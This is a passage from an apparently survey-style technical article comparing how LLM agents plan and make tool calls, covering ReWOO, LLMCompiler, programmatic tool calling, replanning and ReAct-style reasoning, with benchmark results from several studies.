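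Xu and colleagues also describe a task that doesn't suit ReWOO. In ALFWorld, the agent must put a vase in a safe in a room with drawers, shelves and cabinets, but the planner doesn't know where the vase is. The planner would have to plan a search of every possible place, whereas an agent in a loop can stop searching as soon as it sees the vase.

ReWOO still serves as a baseline. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and solve problems the user hasn't mentioned, includes a version of ReWOO with the same three stages and labeled evidence.

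### LLMCompiler: running the graph in parallel

ReWOO was designed mainly to save tokens. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMCompiler, which was designed to save time as well. A planner writes the calls with placeholders, a task fetching unit works out which ones are ready, and an executor runs those in parallel. The fetching unit is ordinary software that doesn't need a language model.

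The main example in "An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling" is the question of how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes a search for each company and a calculation with placeholders for the two results. The fetching unit sends out both searches together, since neither depends on the other. When both values arrive, it replaces the placeholders with them and sends out the calculation. The planner can also stream its output, so that the first search starts before the plan is finished.

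LLMCompiler was much faster than ReAct. On HotpotQA questions that compare two things, it cut the average time with GPT-3.5 from 7.1 to 4.0 seconds, with about the same accuracy (62.0% against 62.5%). On a movie recommendation task that needs eight searches, it cut the time from 20.5 to 5.5 seconds and raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%. Another test used 113 questions written for the paper, with more complicated dependencies, such as whether Florida or New York spends more on healthcare across the public and private sectors. Answering that question takes four searches, two sums and a comparison. With GPT-4, the time on the 113 questions fell from 35.9 to 16.7 seconds and accuracy hardly changed.

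Where accuracy rose, the plan seems to have helped by making sure every call happened. ReAct sometimes repeated a search or answered before it had looked up all the movies. Adding instructions against these errors raised its movie score from 68.6% to the 72.5% above, so part of its original disadvantage came from the prompt. In the 113-question experiment, the open model LLaMA-2 70B repeated calls in about 20% of cases with ReAct, and LLMCompiler raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 68.1%.

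Kim and colleagues also tested a shopping task, in which LLMCompiler bought the right product for 48.2% of requests and ReAct for 19.8%. This comparison is weaker evidence about planning, because LLMCompiler had a special tool that opened all the products in a search result and collected their details. ReAct tended to choose before it had looked at enough products.

LLMCompiler can also send results back to the planner and ask for a new graph. It did this for the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because the planner couldn't determine in advance which partial solutions would look promising. The planner still predicts each graph in one step, but the whole system now runs in a loop. *Efficient Function Orchestration for Large Language Models* (2025) refines the scheduling by accounting for how many processors are available as well as which calls depend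 on others.

### Programs that call tools

A model can also write its plan in a programming language. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which each action is a piece of Python. It compared Python with JSON and plain text in two experiments on 17 models. In the first, each action contained exactly one call, so Python's loops and variables were no help, and Python was the best format for 8 models. In the second, models could combine calls freely on 82 tasks that typically required several tools, and Python had the highest success rate for 12 models, including ties. The best model, a version of GPT-4, completed 74.4% of these tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. The difference between the experiments suggests that much of the benefit came from combining calls, and not only from the models' familiarity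 with Python, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

CodeAct is a multi-step method overall, because the model reads the output of each program and can then write another, for up to ten turns in the second experiment. GPT-4 averaged 5.5 turns with Python and more than seven with the other formats.

The laboratories have since built similar features into their products under the name programmatic tool calling. Anthropic launched its version in November 2025. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which members of a team have exceeded their travel budgets. With ordinary calls, the model would fetch a list of 20 people, request each person's expenses, and read more than 2,000 expense items. With the new feature, it writes one Python script that fetches the list, requests all the expenses in parallel, adds them up and compares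 the totals with the limits. The script pauses at each call until the developer's software returns a result, which goes to the script instead of the model's context. The model reads only the script's final output, which contains the names and totals of two or three people.

Anthropic reported that average usage on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, and that accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%. Its current guide, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports more mixed results. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the feature cut billed input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations where each turn needs only one or two calls, it didn't improve scores and cost about 8% more.

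The July blog post *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, which uses JavaScript, as part of GPT-5.6. In November, InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026) reported a similar experimental feature in Anthropic's coding agent, for running commands and for reading and editing files. In *Speculative Programmatic Tool Calling*, Zhang (2026) proposes a counterpart to LLMCompiler's streaming, in which likely calls are launched while the model is still writing the program. If the finished program makes those calls, the results are ready sooner. Zhang expects this to be most useful with slow tools, such as other language models.

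### When a program stops being a fixed plan

Code without branches or loops specifies a fixed sequence of calls, as a nested list does. The poster solution would be four lines of Python, with variables in place of labels. The calls are also fixed when code loops over items that the model has written out. One of Anthropic's examples queries sales for five named regions, so it always makes the same five calls.

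In the travel budget script, though, the model couldn't have listed the calls in advance, because the script requests expenses once for each team member and the model doesn't know how many there are. When a script branches, even the choice of function can depend on an earlier result. Another of Anthropic's scripts checks the size of a file, then calls one tool to read all of it if it is small and a different tool to read a summary if it is large. Kim and colleagues note that a planner can prepare for simple branches like this one, but that replanning may be better when the possibilities are more complex.

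What the model fixes in advance is therefore a rule for choosing calls. If P is the program, the next call is

aₜ₊₁ = P(x, o₁, …, oₜ)

A ReAct agent's next call can depend on the same things, but the model chooses it after reading the observations. P can distinguish only between cases that the model wrote a test for. One of Anthropic's scripts checks three servers in turn and stops when one returns the status "healthy". If the tool returned "OK" instead, a model reading it would treat the server as healthy, but the script would check all three servers and print nothing.

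In a ReAct loop, the model usually reads the results and uses them to choose the next call. In a program, results can affect which calls happen next even though the model doesn't read them. Comparing a program with a ReAct agent therefore tests the value of having the model read the results, while comparing a fixed list of calls with a ReAct agent also tests the value of reacting to results at all.

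OpenAI and Anthropic make the same distinction in their advice. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends programs when the control flow is predictable and direct calls when each result needs "fresh model judgment". Anthropic likewise considers programs a weak fit when the model has to reason about each result before making the next call. A program can still suit a long chain of dependent calls. Every call in the poster solution depends on the one before, but none requires judgment about the result. A program can also call another language model to interpret a result, as ReWOO's plans did, although that model can influence later calls only in ways the program allows.

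### Looping inside the model

A model that must commit to a whole plan may benefit from more computation first. Writing thoughts is one way to get it. A looped language model gets it by passing its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token:

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = F(h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

Here h⁽ᵗ⁾ is the internal state after t passes and F is the repeated block of layers. The extra passes add no text to the context and no parameters to the model, but they increase the computation for each token.

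In August 2026, Popescu and colleagues tested whether this helps with tool calls. Their cleanest test compared two small models, OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, with looped versions that other researchers had made from them. They fine-tuned all four on the same examples of tool use and ran the looped versions with eight passes. The table shows the percentage of Berkeley leaderboard tasks that each model got right.

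| Model | One tool offered, one call | Several tools offered, one call | Several calls to one function | Several calls, several tools offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, ordinary | 59.2 | 50.0 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| OLMo, looped | 55.0 | 58.0 | 26.5 | 14.5 |
| Llama, ordinary | 29.8 | 28.5 | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama, looped | 43.5 | 40.5 | 31.0 | 6.0 |

The data only partly support the researchers' conclusion that looping mainly helps with tasks that combine several calls. The largest gains, 12 and 17 points, were on tasks with several calls to one function. But scores barely rose in the hardest of the four categories, where the model also had to choose among tools, and Llama improved by 12 to 14 points on single calls too. On API-Bank, where most tasks need one call, the looped OLMo scored 3.1 points lower than the ordinary one, while the looped Llama scored 1.6 points higher.

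The team also tested Ouro, a family of models that were looped from the start. On the nested tasks in NESTFUL, the fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B reached the right answer 37.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the released version of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with about three times as many parameters. The two use fairly similar amounts of computation, since Ouro makes up to four passes. Ouro's lead over the Qwen models that the team fine-tuned was much larger but is less informative, because the training seems to have worked badly for Qwen. After it, Qwen3-4B got only 2.5% of the tasks with several calls to one function right, whereas the released version got 87.5%. Ouro has no matching unlooped model that would show whether looping caused its advantage, and the study didn't compare looping with written thoughts.

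Varying the number of passes without changing the model gives better evidence that the passes themselves matter. Scores on both benchmarks generally rose with more passes and then leveled off. In one nested task, the smaller Ouro model had to turn a list of numbers into a string and then normalize the string. With one pass, it called a function that didn't exist and left out the second call. With two, it wrote both calls, but the first function still didn't exist and the placeholder named the wrong output field. With three, it wrote the correct plan, and a fourth pass changed nothing. Ouro also has a trained gate that can end the passes early for easy tokens. With this gate, the larger model matched its four-pass score on NESTFUL while using fewer passes on average.

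## What seeing results between calls adds

More computation can improve a one-step plan, but it can't supply a fact that only a tool call can return. An agent in a loop has that fact before it writes its next call. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, notes that many designers treat step-by-step execution as the safe default for this reason. This reasoning is sound in principle, but the evidence that real models benefit is mixed.

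### The argument for feedback

Another survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), calls a system open-loop if the agent acts only on its first observation, and closed-loop if new observations keep changing what it does. The argument for closing the loop has four steps:

1. In a fixed plan, the choice of every call depends only on the query x, even if placeholders fill in some arguments later.
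2. In a loop, the next call can depend on the query and on every earlier result: aₜ = g(x, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁).
3. A loop can reproduce any fixed plan by making the same calls whatever the results are.
4. The best possible loop is therefore at least as good as the best possible fixed plan.

For a single choice, let V(a, o) be the value of making call a after seeing result o. Then

E[maxₐ V(a, o)] ≥ maxₐ E[V(a, o)]

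where E is the average over possible results. On the left, the agent picks the best call for each result. On the right, it picks one call and makes it regardless. The two sides are equal if the same call is best after every result, as in the poster problem but not in the question about the Colorado orogeny.

The objection is that the argument compares ideal agents. Under step 3, a loop could ignore useless results, but a real model might be distracted by them. Each turn also gives the model another chance to misread a result, choose the wrong tool or repeat itself. The four steps don't show that the extra information helps more than these extra errors hurt.

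### A toy case

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off. A task needs three calls, and the right second call depends on which of two outcomes the first call returns. Each generation is correct 95% of the time, whether it contains one call or three, and any error makes the task fail. The one-step planner guesses the more likely outcome, which has probability p.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Outcomes split 60/40 | Outcomes split 95/5 |
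|---|---|---|---|
| One-step plan that guesses | 0.95 × p | 57% | 90% |
| Three-turn loop | 0.95³ | 86% | 86% |
| One-step plan that covers both outcomes | 0.95 | 95% | 95% |

The loop is much more accurate than the guess when the outcome is uncertain, but less accurate when the outcome is nearly certain. If each generation is correct with probability r and the loop takes n turns, guessing is more accurate when p is greater than rⁿ⁻¹. Here that threshold is 0.95², or about 90%. With ten turns and still only one uncertain result, it falls to 63%. With three turns and a model that is right 99% of the time, it rises to 98%, so more reliable models have less to gain from guessing.

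Two of the assumptions favor the plan. If every call carries its own 5% risk, even when the model writes all three together, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95³ × p and can never beat the loop. The calculation also assumes that the loop never corrects a mistake. If the loop caught every error and could retry each turn once, it would succeed 99.3% of the time.

The third strategy makes the calls for both outcomes, so the model doesn't have to guess. The model writes five calls: the first, both versions of the second, and a third to follow each version. Ordinary software then keeps the results that match the first call's outcome. If the model has to pick out the right results itself, that takes another generation and the chance of success falls to 90%. The strategy only works when the model can list the outcomes in advance and the unnecessary calls do no harm, so an agent can use it to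 look up two flights but shouldn't use it to book them. The number of calls also grows quickly, since ten successive two-way choices produce 1,024 possible sequences.

### NESTFUL: a comparison with several confounds

NESTFUL, the benchmark that contains the poster problem, has 1,861 tasks, all with executable tools. Basu and colleagues built 1,415 of them from an existing set of mathematical word problems. Together, these use 40 tools, and they need 5.1 calls each on average. The other 446 are synthetic coding tasks, which together use more than 880 tools and need 2.1 calls each on average. The team kept only tasks whose reference calls ran correctly and gave the expected answer.

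Full-sequence accuracy is the share of tasks in which every predicted call matches the reference. The win rate is the share in which the calls run and produce the right answer, so it also counts solutions that use a different sequence of calls. With three worked examples, GPT-4o tied for the best win rate at 60%, but its full-sequence accuracy was only 28%.

In an analysis of the four best models, which wrote all their calls in one step, scores fell as the calls became more nested. The models solved about 75% of tasks with a single dependency, but their scores dropped sharply at depths of two or more, where depth is the length of the longest chain of dependencies. They also did worse when one call needed the outputs of two others. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the subject of the tasks probably changes with depth too. A task with one dependency usually has two calls, which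 is typical of the coding tasks but not the mathematical ones. The analysis included no ReAct agents, so we can't tell from it whether reading results helps more as tasks get deeper.

Basu and colleagues ran a ReAct agent, limited to ten steps, with a few of the models. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | One step, one example | One step, three examples | ReAct, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
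| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 60 | 46 |
| Hammer2.0-7b | 16 | 25 | 7 |

The researchers compare the ReAct agent with the one-example condition. The ReAct agent scored higher with both large models and lower with Hammer, a small model specialized in function calling. AgentLM-13B, which other researchers had trained on agent trajectories, scored zero in both conditions.

These differences can't be attributed to feedback alone. The one-step prompt included a worked example and the ReAct prompt had none, which should favor one-step prediction. But one-step prediction also required labels and placeholders in a syntax that the open models had not learned in training, while the ReAct agent could copy a value. Two more examples raised DeepSeek-V3's one-step score by 17 points, to well above its ReAct score, so much of its difficulty was probably with the format. The ReAct agents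 also sometimes worked out a tool's answer themselves and still got credit for a correct result. Finally, ReAct added written thoughts as well as observations.

Even without these confounds, NESTFUL would be a poor test of the argument for feedback, because in problems like the poster problem a loop can help only by making mistakes less likely or easier to fix.

Later work suggests that planning in one step and working in a loop are partly separate skills. Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025), in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*, fine-tuned two small models on 12,000 synthetic tasks and tested them on similar tasks with new tools, where they could read each result. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48% to 86%, but its win rate on NESTFUL fell from 16% to 4%. (The 16% comes from an earlier version of the NESTFUL results; the current version gives 11%.) Qwen2.5-7B improved on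 both, from 11% to 71% in the loop and from 28% to 32% on NESTFUL. Some of the contrast arises because the training tasks resembled the new test much more than they resembled NESTFUL.

### Changing only what the agent reads

A cleaner experiment keeps the loop and varies the observations. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026) did this with agents that write code for chip-design software. In one version, the agent's code ran but returned nothing. In another, the agent learned only whether the code had passed or failed. In the full version, it could read the printed output, the error traces, the result of each check and the state of the design. Scores rose in that order, both overall and on each of the three sets of design tools. The model and the loop were the same in every version, so the gains must come from the content of the observations. The full version presumably beat the pass/fail version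 because an error trace shows what to fix.

*AEROS* (2026) reports a simpler robotics test in which an alignment step failed at random 30% of the time. A robot that followed a static plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, and one that replanned after every step succeeded in all 100, taking an average of 0.7 extra steps. The static plan's score is what one would expect if every failed alignment ruined the task. The experiment is therefore close to a demonstration of the argument's logic, with a planner reliable enough that the extra turns added no errors.

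### Full plans that allow for failure

An agent doesn't have to choose between reading nothing and reading everything. It can write a complete plan, run it, and write a new one only if something goes wrong. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared this approach with a step-by-step loop. If call k fails, the new plan is

P′ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

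where q is the query and π is the model. A loop would have the same information at that point. The difference is that the loop also consults the model after every successful call.

The tasks were questions about structured databases and combinations of HotpotQA questions. One example question is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The agent looks up Google and Instagram, follows a link to Instagram's parent company and compares the two companies. It can plan all of these steps in advance by using placeholders. Both methods used the same tools, the same ten worked examples and the same limit of 30 calls.

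Across five datasets and four models, the two methods were within four percentage points of each other in 17 of 20 comparisons. The table shows the three exceptions.

| Model and dataset | Full plan, accuracy (%) | Step-by-step loop, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, GrailQA | 84.5 | 69.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GraphQ | 74.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, combined HotpotQA | 51.7 | 61.5 |

GrailQA and GraphQ are database tasks, and the HotpotQA questions require searching text. The loop typically used two to three times as many input tokens. Otani and colleagues reasonably conclude that the loop has no consistent accuracy advantage on well-defined data tasks. But in their statistical analysis, two of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B, did significantly better with the loop on the HotpotQA questions, where results are less predictable.

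Gemini's poor results in the loop are good evidence for the objection that more turns bring more errors. It repeated an identical call on 45.5% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.9% when it wrote full plans. When the researchers made the search tool less reliable, the figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. One question asked which of two directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and film producer. After a failed search, the agent in the loop kept rewording its query about Schlesinger and eventually sent the same one twice. The planning agent moved on to Albert, then returned to Schlesinger with a more specific query. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing the whole remaining plan draws the model's attention back to the goal.

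Repetition doesn't always lower accuracy so much. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of HotpotQA cases with the loop and 6.3% with full plans, but its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower with the loop.

These results don't show that feedback is unnecessary, because the model could read what its calls returned and replan up to eight times, whereas ReWOO's plans were fixed. The method also relies on failures being obvious. It counts a call as failed only if the call returns no valid result, so an ordinary search for the board game *San Marco* that returned a page about Venice would not trigger a new plan. Otani and colleagues' search tool made such cases less likely by doing some of the reading itself. It was an agent that read the documents and answered only if it found supporting evidence.

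### Replanning on the web

An agent often sees things on a website that the planner could not have known. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) gives the example of following the top contributor to a GitHub project. The first plan can only be to open the list of contributors and follow whoever is at the top. Once the list is open, a new plan can include the person's name.

The team tested this approach on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website. A planner wrote the high-level steps, and a second model, the executor, turned them into clicks and typing. The executor could read the page in every condition. With the best-trained executor, the success rate was 37.0% without a planner, 43.6% with a fixed plan and 53.9% with a new plan after every step. With an executor that had no special training, the rates were 9.9%, 29.6% and 44.2%.

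The gain from replanning is probably real, since it appeared with all three executors tested, but its size is uncertain. The replanning model had extra training on examples of replanning, and with 165 tasks a ten-point gain is slightly less than two standard errors. The study also found that a bad plan can be worse than none. The best-trained executor succeeded on only 23.6% of tasks when paired with a planner that had no training on these sites.

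*WebDART* (2025) tested a GPT-4o agent with and without replanning. On shopping tasks, replanning raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.5% and cut the average number of navigation steps from 32.9 to 18.2, because the agent could use a filter or sorting option it noticed on the page instead of opening products one at a time. On a copy of Reddit, accuracy rose only from 19.8% to 20.9%, although the agent again took fewer steps. Replanning therefore seems to help most when a page offers a shortcut that changes the rest of the task.

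A plan in the prompt may make little difference when the agent already reads every page. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Shahnovsky and Dror (2026) compared a step-by-step agent with one that wrote a full plan first and saw it again at each step. With GPT-4o-mini, the step-by-step agent completed 38.4% of 812 WebArena tasks and the planning agent completed 36.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

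### No single winner across tasks

In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues published a wider comparison in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* One agent followed a plan without changing it, another revised the remaining plan after each step, and a third was a plain ReAct loop. The benchmarks were the household game ALFWorld, two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software. The table gives success rates in percent.

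| Benchmark | Model | Fixed plan | Plan with replanning | ReAct loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6 | 63.3 | 44.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.0 | 66.2 | 53.5 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 51.5 | 55.0 | 11.2 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 14.7 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.2 | 39.5 | 38.4 |
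| | Qwen3.6-35B | 30.3 | 23.9 | 17.9 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 24.7 | 17.0 | 12.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.2 | 38.9 | 45.5 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.4 | 31.5 | 33.2 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 29.0 | 36.4 | 31.8 |

Replanning was the best of the three in five rows, the fixed plan in four and the ReAct loop in three. The pattern is clearest in ALFWorld, where replanning was best with every model, which makes sense because the agent doesn't know where objects are until it looks. On SWE-bench, two of the three models did better with a fixed plan, possibly because fixing a bug tends to involve the same broad steps each time, so revising them helps less. On the web tasks, the best method depended on the model.

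The fixed plans beat ReAct even in ALFWorld, but the agent could still use what it saw while carrying out a step; it just never rewrote the plan. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Gemma scored 11.2% with ReAct despite reading every result, so the low score must come from some weakness of the loop other than a lack of feedback.

Oota and colleagues also gave the ReAct agent a plan to follow, but the agent often drifted from it. In ALFWorld, the agent carried out the planned steps in order in only 22 to 27% of trajectories, and almost never did so when the plan had more than seven steps. These figures are rough, because the software that checked the order agreed only weakly with human judges, who also agreed only weakly with each other. The plan raised success in ALFWorld by at most four points. If a model in a loop tends to abandon its plan, software that enforces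 the plan may help for reasons largely unrelated to when the model reads results.

### How often to replan

Revising a plan has costs as well as benefits. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should write a new plan only if

E[V(c, p_new)] − V(c, p_old) > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

Here V is the reward the agent can expect in context c if it follows a given plan. The first two costs are the text and time that planning takes. The third is the harm from changing course too often, which the researchers model as

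C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

where k is a constant, f is how often the agent replans and Q is the average quality of its plans. Frequent replanning does little harm if the plans are good, but an agent with poor plans may keep switching between goals and finish none of them.

To test the idea, Llama-3.3-70B was made to plan at fixed intervals in two environments, a survival game called Crafter and a search through a partly hidden graph. The agent saw every observation in all conditions, so only the frequency of planning varied. In both environments, it did best at an intermediate frequency and worse when it planned at every step or never. In the graph search, the agent retraced its steps most when it planned at every step, which fits the idea that instability from frequent planning hurts performance.

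*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Its agent, a trained Llama-3.1-8B, did best in the simulated world BabyAI when it updated its plan at every step. Updating every five steps lowered its success rate by 14.96%, as the agent kept acting on outdated plans. The formula offers one way to reconcile the two results. The PilotRL model was trained to plan, which should raise Q and make frequent replanning less harmful, while Paglieri and colleagues used a model without such training. But the PilotRL model had also learned to work with a fresh plan at every step, so longer intervals were unfamiliar to it.

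The best interval probably varies within a task too, because a plan becomes less useful as the situation changes and can fail suddenly after a surprising observation. When Paglieri and colleagues asked a model to plan only when necessary, it tended to plan either always or never. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to plan, first on examples that mixed steps with and without plans and then by reinforcement learning. In Crafter, the trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model, with a reward of 0.387 versus 0.379, and generated 85% fewer tokens.

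## What written reasoning adds when the feedback is the same

Two agents can read the same results but differ in whether they write reasoning before the next call. The effect of that writing is S(1,1) − S(0,1), the score of a ReAct loop minus the score of an act-only agent. In the original ReAct experiments, it was about two points when the model answered questions with Wikipedia, and much more in a household game and an online store. Later estimates range from almost nothing to 20 points. Few of them use an act-only agent as the control, so they depend on how much reasoning the comparison agent wrote.

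### Two comparisons from 2024

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) tested assistants on 1,032 scenarios, many of them phone tasks such as sending a message or setting a reminder. A simulated user answers the assistant's questions, and some tools work only if the phone's settings allow it. The score measures how closely the assistant's trajectory matches a list of required events. The researchers ran four models with a two-sentence prompt and again with a ReAct prompt.

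| Model | Short prompt | ReAct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 63.7 |

Each model's score changed by less than one point. Lu and colleagues suggest that the exchanges with the user and the tools already gave the model a reasoning process. For example, if the agent tries to send a text while cellular service is off, the tool returns a connection error. The agent can then turn the service on and try again, so a written thought adds little. But the short prompt didn't forbid reasoning, so the baseline wasn't strictly an act-only agent.

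The other comparison comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark that ReAct's lead author helped create. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes a database of orders or flights. An attempt succeeds only if the final database is correct and the agent has told the customer everything required. In the retail tasks, the strongest models did best with native function calling, followed by a text-based ReAct prompt and then the act-only version of that prompt.

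Thoughts helped within the text format, but native calling without required thoughts helped more. The researchers think thoughts help a model connect observations to actions when their formats are unfamiliar to it. If so, ReAct helped partly by compensating for an awkward format. Giving the native agents a "think" function didn't raise scores, and the researchers suspect this is because most of these models hadn't been trained to reason that way.

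### Verma and colleagues' critique

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that ReAct's success in planning tasks had little to do with its thoughts. They tested this in ALFWorld, the household game, by changing only the worked examples in the prompt. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games per prompt, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60.

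Several of their changes concerned the reasoning:

- They gathered all the thoughts in an example into one thought at the start, and reworded them so that they didn't mention objects the agent had yet to find. In a second version they also removed the names of objects and places.
- They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase that contained nothing about the task.
- They reversed the order of the subtasks within a thought.
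- They added two invalid actions, each followed by the game's reply that nothing happens, in examples that no longer pointed out what to do next. Another version explained why the actions had failed.

Verma and colleagues also varied how well the examples matched the agent's task. ALFWorld has six types of task, and the original ReAct prompt always contained two examples of the same type as the agent's task. They replaced one or both with examples of another type. The table shows success rates in percent for the most informative changes.

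| Model | Original prompt | Thoughts moved to the start | Placebo thoughts | Failed actions added | Both examples of another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts raised the success rates of all three GPT models by 17 to 20 points, and the placebo hardly lowered them. Mismatched examples nearly eliminated success for every model, although the six task types share most of their actions. When GPT-3.5-Instruct was given examples of putting one object somewhere but had to put two there, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly imitating examples that resembled the task, which they call approximate retrieval. They also concluded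 that anyone using ReAct has to write new examples for each kind of problem.

### How far the critique reaches

In the original experiments, ReAct and the act-only agent both saw examples of the right type, with the same actions and observations, so the gap between them must come from the thoughts and not from sensitivity to examples. That sensitivity is real, and similar examples can explain why both agents could play at all. To show that thoughts are useless without similar examples, Verma and colleagues would have needed an act-only run with mismatched examples, which they didn't report.

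The improvement from moving the thoughts is also stronger evidence against alternating thoughts and actions than against reasoning. The prompt still gave the agent an example of reasoning to copy, a plan at the start, and the agent still read every result. Oota and colleagues' later experiments fit this interpretation, since agents that followed a plan beat a plain ReAct loop in ALFWorld with all three models tested.

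The placebo's effect varied more across models than the paper's conclusion suggests. Claude 3 Opus, the best player with the original prompt, fell from 34 wins in 60 games to 18, a drop of about three standard errors, so the content of the thoughts in its examples clearly mattered. That content may have mattered less for the GPT models because they made poor use of their own thoughts. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct chose an invalid action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 80% of the time.

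The examples in the prompt don't all have to match the task, and one relevant example was often enough. When only one of the two examples was of another type, GPT-3.5-Instruct fell to 17.9%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher than with the original prompt. A prompt with one example of each type also worked about as well as the original for GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Opus.

Some of the low scores may reflect trouble with the format. GPT-4 won fewer games than either GPT-3.5 model, and Claude 3 Haiku wrote no valid actions. The older GPT-3 had done far better with ReAct in Yao and colleagues' experiments. A prompt written for models that continue a text may work poorly with models trained for chat. If so, changing the examples could help or hurt for reasons unrelated to planning.

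The argument from similarity doesn't apply directly to agents that use no examples. The text prompts in *τ-bench* contained no examples, and ReAct still beat the act-only agent. Native function calling also normally works from tool descriptions alone. Verma and colleagues experimented only with one game and with models available in the spring of 2024, and they call for similar scrutiny of prompting methods in other kinds of problem.

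### ReAct and native calling on the same tasks

In *MCP-AgentBench*, described earlier, the gap between the two modes depends partly on how many tools the agent can choose from. Half of the tasks need one server, a program that offers a group of related tools. The other half need several servers, which gives the agent far more tools. The table averages the scores that Guo and colleagues report for each half.

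| Model | One server, ReAct | One server, native | Several servers, ReAct | Several servers, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| o3-mini | 53.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 52.7 | 43.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.3 | 55.7 | 42.0 | 60.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.7 | 63.0 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.3 | 44.0 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.0 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 17.0 |

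Claude 4 Sonnet's overall advantage with native calling comes entirely from tasks with several servers, and so does most of Qwen's sharp drop with native calling. The extra tools thus helped widen the gap between the modes, in favor of native calling for Claude and ReAct for Qwen. This suggests that the gap depends on how each company trained its model to handle tool descriptions and calls. A general benefit of written thoughts would have favored ReAct for both models.

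Several of these models also reasoned in native mode. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason before answering, the Qwen model was a "thinking" version, and Guo and colleagues gave the Claude models a budget of 8,192 tokens for thinking. For these models, a ReAct prompt added to the reasoning they already did. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 have no built-in reasoning mode, so their results come closer to comparing written thoughts with none. ReAct slightly lowered GPT-4o's overall score but raised DeepSeek V3's by 10.3 points.

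### A tool that does nothing

A developer can keep native calling and still add thoughts by giving the model a tool for writing them. Willison's March 2025 blog post, *The "think" tool*, reproduces Anthropic's definition of one. The tool takes a single text argument called "thought", and according to its description, it doesn't obtain new information or change the database. The software only records the text. The tool is almost the same as the "think" action in the original ALFWorld prompt.

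Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *τ-bench*. The tool raised the success rate from 78.3% to 81.2% in the retail tasks. In the airline tasks, it raised the rate from 37.0% to 57.0% when the prompt also gave examples of how to reason about airline requests. Without those examples, the tool helped less, about as much as extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it begins its response.

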